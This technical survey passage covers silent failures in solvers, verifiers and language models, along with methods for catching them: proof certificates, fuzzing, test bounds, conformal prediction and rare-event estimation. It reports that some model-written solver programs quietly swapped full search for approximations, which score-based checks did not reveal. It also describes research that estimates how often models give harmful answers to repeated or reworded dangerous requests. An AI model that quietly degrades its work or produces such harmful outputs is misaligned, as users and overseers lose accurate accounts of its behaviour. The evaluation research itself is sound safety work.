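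| DeepSeek-V3.2, solver library | 44% | 8% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniZinc | 30% | 4% | 66% |

MiniZinc gave the fewest wrong answers with every model, probably because it rejects many faulty descriptions before the search starts. It also gave the fewest answers. A ranking by correct answers alone would put it last for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though its failures were mostly visible.

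The researchers examined 750 wrong answers from programs that used the CP-SAT solver library, and traced all of them to the language model's mistranslation of the problem. The model had left out a constraint (38 per cent), arranged the output differently from what the checker required (36 per cent), solved a famous problem that resembled the one described (16 per cent), or misread a special value in the data (10 per cent). A proof from CP-SAT would not have exposed any of these errors, because it would cover only the problem CP-SAT received.

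They then asked the models for efficient solvers as well as correct ones. Of the resulting Python programs, 16.2 per cent silently lost completeness because the model had replaced a full search with an approximation. The share ranged from 11.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 23.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. The output of such a program doesn't show that it skipped part of the search.

Accuracy sometimes rose when programs lost completeness. On the affected problems, it fell by about 4 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 but rose by about 2 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An approximation can find a good solution before a full search would finish, although typical speed hardly changed on instances that both versions solved. A developer who judged the programs by their scores might therefore never notice that some of them no longer searched completely.

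Each model could revise its program up to four times, but the feedback covered only crashes, badly formatted output and timeouts. Revision could therefore fix these visible failures without fixing the silent ones.

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a problem's hardness affects whether language models can write correct programs for it. The study paired 12 NP-complete problems with similar problems that have fast methods. For example, it paired colouring a network with three colours with colouring one with two. Twelve language models wrote programs for 2,114 versions of these problems. On average, the programs passed every test for 64 per cent of the versions with a fast method and 35 per cent of the NP-complete ones. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94 and 68 per cent.

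Tests on NP-complete problems failed 60.9 per cent of the time. Of these failures, 44.1 per cent were crashes, 33.2 per cent were wrong answers and 22.7 per cent were timeouts. Tests on problems with fast methods failed less often, 37.6 per cent of the time, but wrong answers made up a larger share of the failures, 46.6 per cent. Wrong answers therefore occurred in about 20.2 per cent of all tests on NP-complete problems and 17.5 per cent of all tests on problems with fast methods.

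| Outcome | NP-complete problems | Problems with fast methods |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 20% | 18% |
| Crash | 27% | 9% |
| Timeout | 14% | 11% |

NP-complete problems had twice as many visible failures as the other problems, but hardly any more silent ones. Even the visible failures had little to do with long searches. Almost half of the crashes came from malformed or truncated code, and raising the time limit from one second to ten increased the success rate on NP-complete problems only from 28.5 to 31.9 per cent.

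The wording of a problem mattered about as much as its complexity. Sayeedi and colleagues used language models to rewrite the problems without textbook phrases while preserving the answers. Success on problems with fast methods fell from 86 per cent with the original wording to 56 per cent with the final rewrites, and success on NP-complete problems fell from 61 to 42 per cent. Ordinary rewording would probably lower success less, because the language models kept rewriting each problem, for at most ten rounds, until a panel of models failed to solve it.

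### Forecasting a language model's errors

Frontier models still make silent errors on questions that need almost no search. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. But the probability of answering all four variants correctly on four tries each was only 85.8 per cent on average. Across all the models, 95 per cent of the failures were wrong answers, and most of the rest were refusals or answers cut off at a length limit. (These rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed.)

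Asking the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same question again would expose few of its errors. It had a 97.9 per cent chance of being right at least once in four tries and a 97.5 per cent chance of being right all four times, so on nearly every question it was either always right or always wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the failures to be right all four times came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and the rest from questions that it answered correctly only some of the time.

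A model's failure on one question was only a weak sign that it would fail close variants. The questions came in families of four, and in most families where one of the better models failed, it failed only one question. Different models often failed the same one. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three combined. Another model's failure on a question may therefore be a more useful warning than the same model's failure on a similar question. Shared errors also make agreement between models weaker evidence that an answer is right.

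People's sense of difficulty is an even worse guide to where models will fail. Human and model accuracy were negatively correlated across question types (−0.64). For example, counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

Measures of hardness for conventional solvers are thus at best a rough guide to a language model's errors. The number of variables predicted accuracy on SAT formulas, and NP-completeness predicted crashes and timeouts in generated programs. The clause-to-variable ratio predicted accuracy mainly because it also determines how many solutions a formula has and which answer is usually right. The amount of work a SAT solver had to do did not consistently predict accuracy, although Verma could test this only on small formulas and with models that mostly failed. A frontier model that can solve formulas with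 60 variables would allow a much better test, because the solver's workload varies about 50-fold among formulas of that size.

A forecast is more likely to succeed if researchers fit it to the language model's own errors. *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure* does this with features similar to SATzilla's. The experiments with renamed variables and rewritten problems suggest that such a forecast would also need features of the problem's wording, which hardly affects a SAT solver's running time.

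## What can be checked before deployment?

A user who can check an answer doesn't need to forecast whether it will be wrong. Some solvers give certificates that make this check possible, and a wrong answer fails it, so the failure isn't silent. When a solver gives no certificate, the user must rely on tests, rules for when the solver should decline to answer, and estimates of failures too rare to show up in tests.

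### Proofs from SAT solvers

The usual format for a proof that a formula is unsatisfiable is *DRAT*. A DRAT proof lists clauses to add to the formula or delete from it, and ends by adding the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. Take the four-clause formula from the first section: (1) *x or y*, (2) *x or not y*, (3) *not x or y* and (4) *not x or not y*. Its proof needs only two lines:

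1. Add the clause *x*.
2. Add the empty clause.

The checker tests each line by assuming the new clause is false and applying unit propagation. This leads to a contradiction both times, first through clauses 1 and 2, then through the added clause *x* and clauses 3 and 4. The checker doesn't need to search, so its code can be far simpler than the solver's.

DRAT also allows some clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as adding them can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For example, a solver can add clauses that define a new variable to stand for "x and y". This makes DRAT more powerful than resolution. Pigeonhole formulas, whose resolution proofs grow exponentially, have DRAT proofs of manageable length, although a solver still has to find them.

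Checking was once much slower than solving, because the checker kept every clause the solver had ever learned. In *Bridging the Gap Between Easy Generation and Efficient Verification of Unsatisfiability Proofs*, Heule, Hunt and Wetzler had solvers also record which clauses they deleted, which cut checking time by a factor of ten on medium-to-hard benchmarks. With the checker DRAT-trim, checking takes about as long as solving, according to *DRAT-trim* (ACL2 Seminar, 2014). Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues introduced a later format, LRAT, in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* so that a simple, certified program could check proofs quickly. LRAT adds hints to each line about which clauses to use (clauses 1 and 2 for the first line above).

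Proofs can be too large to store. The SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* reports that a few runs in 2014 produced proofs of more than 100 gigabytes, the limit on local storage. Checking a proof can also take longer than solving the problem. In the 2026 competition for pseudo-Boolean solvers, which reason by adding up inequalities, each solver had one hour per instance and the checker had five. A user who can't store or check a proof at least knows that the answer is unverified.

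The SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) requires main-track solvers to produce proofs that work with one of three checking pipelines. One wrong answer or wrong certificate disqualifies a solver, according to the competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*. Certificates now work at large scale too. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) announces the first formally verified real-time checker for distributed solvers, which increases running time by less than 20 per cent compared with an unverified checker in the same set-up.

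### Proofs about neural networks

In 2022 Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz added proofs to the neural network verifier Marabou. Their method follows the verifier's branches. In each branch, every unit is on, off or bounded linearly, so the verifier only has to show that a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The certificate is a list of multipliers, and the checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier, adds the results and confirms that the sum cannot be true.

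The small network from the section on wrong verdicts, t(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), shows how this works. The property is t(x) < 0.6, so a counterexample would need t(x) ≥ 0.6. The second unit's output, b, satisfies b ≥ 0 and b ≥ 2x − 1.

- If x ≤ 0, the first unit is off and t = −b. Adding b ≥ 0 to −b ≥ 0.6 gives 0 ≥ 0.6, which is impossible.
- If x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs x and t = x − b. Half of b ≥ 0 plus half of b ≥ 2x − 1 gives b ≥ x − 0.5. Adding this to x − b ≥ 0.6 gives 0 ≥ 0.1, which is also impossible.

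The certificate consists of the split at x = 0 and the multipliers for each branch. A checker can use exact fractions, so rounding errors in the verifier's search can't make it accept an invalid proof. Isac and colleagues tested the method on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where it produced proofs in almost all cases with little extra running time. Desmartin and others later began work on a checker in a language that lets programmers prove their code correct.

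Every branch needs its own list of multipliers, so an instance that takes a million branches requires storing and checking a million lists. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding on the machine that runs the network. A checker that derived its inequalities from the network file would have rejected the false verdicts caused by the average-pooling bug, but one that took them from the faulty library might have accepted those verdicts.

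### Witnesses for software

Software verifiers produce *witnesses*, which are usually hints rather than full proofs. Suppose a program sets i to 0 and adds 1 while i is below 10, and the verifier has to show that i equals 10 afterward. A useful witness is "i is at most 10 each time the loop condition is checked". Another program, a *validator*, can confirm that this is true at the start, that each pass keeps it true, and that it implies i equals 10 once the loop ends. If the program has a bug, the witness describes how to reach it.

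*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on SV-COMP, the largest competition for software verifiers, which included 36,402 tasks on C programs. A correct proof of safety earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, so guessing that a program is safe raises the expected score only if the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 17. Each task comes with its expected answer, so a wrong proof is penalized even if no other verifier refutes it. Where the rules require a witness, a correct verdict earns points only if at least one validator confirms the witness.

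One complete run of all the verifiers took nine years of processor time, and validating their witnesses took another eight, largely because many validators examined each witness. The organisers cut the time limit for validating a proof of safety from 15 minutes to 5 to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem is to solve.

The SV-COMP competition doesn't yet support witnesses of correctness in its categories for floating-point numbers and arrays, which neural network code relies on heavily. Validators also make mistakes. In results published by SV-COMP (2026), two of the validators for proofs of safety scored below zero overall. The validator Mopsa's score on one group of 4,859 witnesses implies that it confirmed at least 45 per cent of the 937 it should have rejected. (For most witnesses, the validators decide the "right" verdict by a vote, which counts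 if at least three quarters of them agree.) Validators are large programs that repeat some of the verifier's reasoning, so their approval is weaker evidence than that of a small, formally verified proof checker.

### Proving the wrong thing

No certificate shows that the user posed the right problem. Suppose someone wants to verify that a network tolerates a change in every pixel of up to 3 per cent of the pixel range, and sets ε to 0.03. That value is right if pixel values run from 0 to 1. If they run from 0 to 255, the proof covers changes of only about 0.01 per cent. Checkers will still accept the proof, because it is valid for the problem as stated.

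The user can test the translation by taking an input known to break the property, such as an image altered by 2 per cent that the network misclassifies, and checking that it lies inside the set sent to the verifier. In this example the image would fall outside the set, which would reveal the mistake. A second person can also write the translation independently, and the verifier should return the same verdicts for both versions.

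### How often do mature solvers err?

*Fuzzing*, or running a program on many generated inputs, shows that even mature solvers have bugs that produce wrong answers. The tester needs formulas with known answers, which Winterer, Zhang and Su built in 2020 by fusing pairs of formulas that have the same answer. For example, *x > 0* and *y < 5* are both satisfiable. If a new variable *z* stands for *x + y*, then *x* can be replaced with *z − y*. The fused formula, *z − y > 0 and y < 5*, must also be satisfiable, because any solutions to the two originals give a solution to it.

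Four months of fuzzing revealed 45 confirmed bugs in z3 and a similar solver, CVC4. Of these, 29 affected soundness. In the same year, Mansur and others ran a different fuzzer on seven mature solvers and found 29 previously unknown critical bugs.

These counts don't measure how often users will get wrong answers. Fuzzers are designed to produce strange formulas, and a bug that affects one in three fuzzed formulas may never affect a formula from an engineering project. The counts do show that the bugs remained after years of heavy use, as one would expect of failures that users can't see.

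### What a clean test proves

To estimate an error rate, the tester has to draw instances from the source that matters. Suppose that n independent tests produce no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5 per cent gives an upper limit of roughly

p ≈ 3/n

with 95 per cent confidence. For 3,000 tests the limit is 0.1 per cent, which still allows 1,000 errors in a million uses. With one error in 3,000 tests, the limit rises to about 0.16 per cent. To bring it down to one in a million, the tester would need three million tests without an error.

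The tests must also be independent, and they often aren't. SoundnessBench, the collection of networks with planted mistakes, contains 206 hidden counterexamples. If a verifier gave no false UNSAT on them, the formula would limit its error rate on such cases to 1.4 per cent. But the counterexamples are spread over only 26 networks, and a bug in how a verifier handles one type of network can affect every instance on it. If all the instances on a network pass or fail together, there are effectively 26 tests, and the limit rises to 11 per cent.

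Tests of language models have the same problem. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts the number of failures in use by multiplying a model's measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. The test collected 9,000 responses per model, but from only 90 prompts. If a model never failed, its failure rate on those prompts would probably be below 0.03 per cent. For new prompts, some of which might fail every time, the limit would be 3.3 per cent.

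The limit no longer holds if the instances change, or if developers fix the errors they find and rerun the same tests. If a verifier needs 40 rounds of repairs to pass its 3,000 tests, passing shows only that it can handle those 3,000 instances.

### Declining to answer

A solver can turn some silent failures into visible ones by answering only when it is confident. In *selective prediction*, the solver gives each answer a confidence score and reports "unknown" if the score is below a threshold. The user chooses the threshold on instances with known answers and uses the errors among the accepted answers to calculate a bound on their error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv used this approach for neural network classifiers in 2017. It guarantees, with a chosen statistical confidence such as 95 per cent, that the error rate *among the accepted answers* stays below a chosen limit.

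Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes the result look better than it is. A simple correction divides the allowed 5 per cent chance of a mistaken guarantee equally among the thresholds. If the user tries 20 of them, each gets 0.25 per cent, and the limit on the error rate after a test without errors becomes about 6/n instead of 3/n. If the best threshold accepts 6,000 of 10,000 instances and all 6,000 answers are right, the limit for accepted answers is about 0.1 per cent.

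*Conformal prediction* gives a different guarantee. Instead of one answer it returns a set of possible answers, which contains the right one with a probability of at least 1 − α. It works as follows:

1. Take n past instances with known answers, and score how strange each right answer looks to some model, for example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 instances and α = 0.05, this is the 950th.
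3. For a new instance, return every answer whose score is no higher than that.

The proof assumes that the 999 old instances and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The score of the right answer to the new instance is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it is among the lowest 950 at least 95 per cent of the time. This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model makes the sets larger.

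A solver that answers SAT or UNSAT can meet this guarantee even if many of its definite answers are wrong. Suppose it reports "unknown" whenever the set contains both answers, which happens for 90 per cent of instances. Those sets always contain the correct answer, so the solver could be wrong on half of the remaining 10 per cent and still meet the 95 per cent guarantee overall. Selective prediction instead controls the error rate among the answers the user sees.

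Conformal prediction is a better fit for timeouts. The running-time models described earlier used a normal curve to turn a forecast into a risk, but long runs often don't fit that curve. A user can instead record, for 999 past runs, how far the logarithm of the actual time exceeded its forecast. If the 950th smallest difference is 0.9, then adding 0.9 to the next forecast gives a limit that the run will finish within with a probability of at least 95 per cent, whatever the shape of the distribution. Runs that never finished count as infinitely long, and the limit stays finite as long as there are no more than 49 of them.

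Both methods need known answers and an unchanged source of instances. Their guarantees hold only on average, so all the errors could fall on one family of networks, and a user who cares mostly about that family would have no protection.

### Checking an inference method on simulated people

Nobody can look up a person's true reward, so the results of reward inference can't be checked against it. *Simulation-based calibration* (Talts et al., 2018) instead uses simulated people whose rewards are known. The tester draws a reward from the method's prior (the probabilities it assigns before seeing any data), simulates the behaviour of someone with that reward, and runs the method on that behaviour to get, say, 99 samples from the posterior. The tester then counts how many samples fall below the true value of some quantity, such as the reward for riding a ferry. If the method computes the posterior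 correctly, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely.

This would expose a sampler that gets stuck. Suppose the posterior always has two separate peaks, and the sampler always misses the smaller one, which holds 20 per cent of the probability. In about 200 of 1,000 simulations, the true value will lie in the missed peak, beyond all 99 samples, giving a count of 0 or 99. About 16 of the other simulations will give one of those counts by chance, making about 216 in total, compared with the 20 expected from a correct sampler. As the earlier section showed, comparing several chains on real data can easily miss the same fault.

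The simulated people choose exactly as the method assumes, so the test can't reveal a wrong model of choice. It also can't show whether the method learns anything, because a program that always returned samples from the prior, whatever the behaviour, would pass.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

An ordinary test can't measure a failure that happens once in a hundred million uses. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate such probabilities with far fewer samples. The methods were tested on three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random text. They estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice, for tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model. To find the true probabilities,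 Wu and Hilton ran the model 4.3 billion times.

One approach was *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different source where the rare output is common, then corrects for the change. Suppose half of the new inputs produce the output, and each of those is 500,000 times as common in the new source as in the original. Each one then counts as 1/500,000, and since they make up half of the sample, the estimated probability of the output is one in a million.

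The other approach estimates, without searching for examples, how often the model would produce the rare output. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the rare output. The estimate can be biased, because uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other.

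Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second approach because finding an example can be impossible. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a particular hash, but you can still estimate that hash's probability by treating the output as random.

However, importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. To score these estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. They propose a score that stays finite for estimates of zero, and a new method that reaches the rare output in stages. For example, if each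 of six stages keeps a tenth of the cases, the final probability is one in a million. The new method's estimates were less biased than those of the recombination method but varied more from token to token. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate, which someone deciding whether a model is safe might well prefer to underestimating.

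In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to larger models and whole responses. They made an unsafe version of each model by changing its internal activity, sampled harmful responses from that version, and corrected for how much less likely the original model was to produce them. Their results matched those of plain sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. They also showed that testing a request once reveals little. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely response, but to 74 per cent of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

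When another model rephrased one request, the estimated probability that the tested model would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 per cent. The lower figure is hard to check because Angell and colleagues' comparison used 10,000 samples per request, too few to measure such a rare event. The estimation method also needs access to the tested model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

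Importance sampling can also fail silently. Suppose a model misbehaves in two different ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the unsafe version produces only the first. Repeated estimates will then agree closely on half the true risk. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well current methods avoid this in *PosteriorBench*. They collected a billion responses from a model with 0.8 billion parameters and picked out those with simple unwanted features, such as a profane word. They then measured how closely each method's artificial examples resembled the real ones. No method produced a close match with little computation. Simpler methods, such as writing a special prompt, stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model, and their examples still matched the real ones poorly. Training a copy of the model on real examples worked better, but finding enough of those took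 about a million runs, and the methods were meant to avoid that much computation.

### Forecasting from near misses

A developer may want to know how bad the worst case will be among many more queries than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from near misses. For each test query they measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. They convert it to a score,

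ψ = −log(−log p),

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line, which Jones and colleagues extend to rarer queries.

Suppose one query in 100 has a score above −2 (p = 0.06 per cent) and one in 1,000 has a score above −1.5 (p = 1.1 per cent). Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to this threshold. The forecast for one query in 100,000 is therefore −0.5, so the worst of 100,000 queries should produce the behaviour about 19 per cent of the time.

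Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. This rose to 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of saying the same thing.

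Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer, instead of using that fixed sentence, and their forecasts were also accurate. Their test was easier because they forecast only about twice as many queries as they measured, and a random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the queries in use differ from those in the test. Even if both come from the same source, a small sample can miss a rare kind of query. If one query in 10,000 is in a language that the model handles badly, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90 per cent chance of including none of that kind, but a million queries in use will include about 100. When the test misses them, the line describes only the other queries.

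Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that this kind of error is common. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability across prompts that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low, even though it covered only eight times as many prompts as the test.

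They argue that no forecaster can fix this if a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, so they change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, and adjust the model to reduce the error of the forecast from the first to the second. They discard any adjustment that would make an input riskier. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error on new inputs by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. Presumably the training inputs must include the rare kinds that matter, because the training would not make failures on missing kinds easier to forecast.

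### A worked procedure

Suppose a company wants to verify 10,000 robustness instances for each new version of a network that controls when warehouse robots brake. It could combine the methods above as follows.

1. *Describe the expected instances.* The company collects instances from earlier versions and measures their features, such as those in the Difficulty Profile. Instance space analysis can then show which kinds its tests leave out. Researchers have tested such maps on timetabling and many other problems, but a flat map can hide differences that matter.
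2. *Plant cases with known answers.* It trains 3,000 small networks with the same operations as the real one, hides one counterexample in each, and confirms that the verifier never reports UNSAT. It also includes networks that are robust by design, to catch false alarms. SoundnessBench has shown that planting exposes real bugs, though with far fewer networks.
3. *Fit a timeout model.* It runs a sample of instances to the end, fits a random forest and adds a conformal margin. Kaulen and colleagues tested forests that predict timeouts on 11 verification benchmarks, but the margin is untested for verifiers.
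4. *Require certificates where they exist.* For each SAT verdict, it runs the network on the counterexample. For each UNSAT verdict, it asks for a proof and passes it to a checker that reads the network file directly. SAT solvers do this routinely on a large scale. For neural networks, the evidence comes from small ones.
5. *Set a rule for declining.* If a proof is missing or too large to check, the company reports "unknown" unless a second verifier, which doesn't share a bounds library with the first, also reports UNSAT and the instance resembles those in the tests. It sets the threshold for "resembles" on the planted cases, and tests the finished rule on new ones. Selective prediction has a solid theory, but this use of it is untested.
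6. *Monitor for change.* It compares the features and running times of each new batch with the old ones, and mixes fresh planted cases into every batch. If anything shifts, it repeats steps 2, 3 and 5. Running times would reveal many changes at no extra cost. Whether they would reveal the changes that cause wrong verdicts is untested.

Suppose that for one version the verifier times out on 1,500 instances, finds 500 genuine counterexamples and reports UNSAT on 8,000, of which 6,000 have proofs that pass the check. At most 4,000 instances can be unsafe. If the verifier made no mistakes on the 3,000 planted cases, it wrongly passes at most 0.1 per cent of unsafe instances, with 95 per cent confidence. We should therefore expect at most four false UNSAT verdicts, all among the 2,000 without a checked proof, and the rule for declining should remove some of these false verdicts.

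The limit of four depends on the verifier making no more mistakes on the company's unsafe instances than on the planted ones. That assumption would be hard to defend if the company had also used this verifier to train the network, because training might have favoured networks that the verifier wrongly passes. The checked proofs for the 6,000 instances would still hold.
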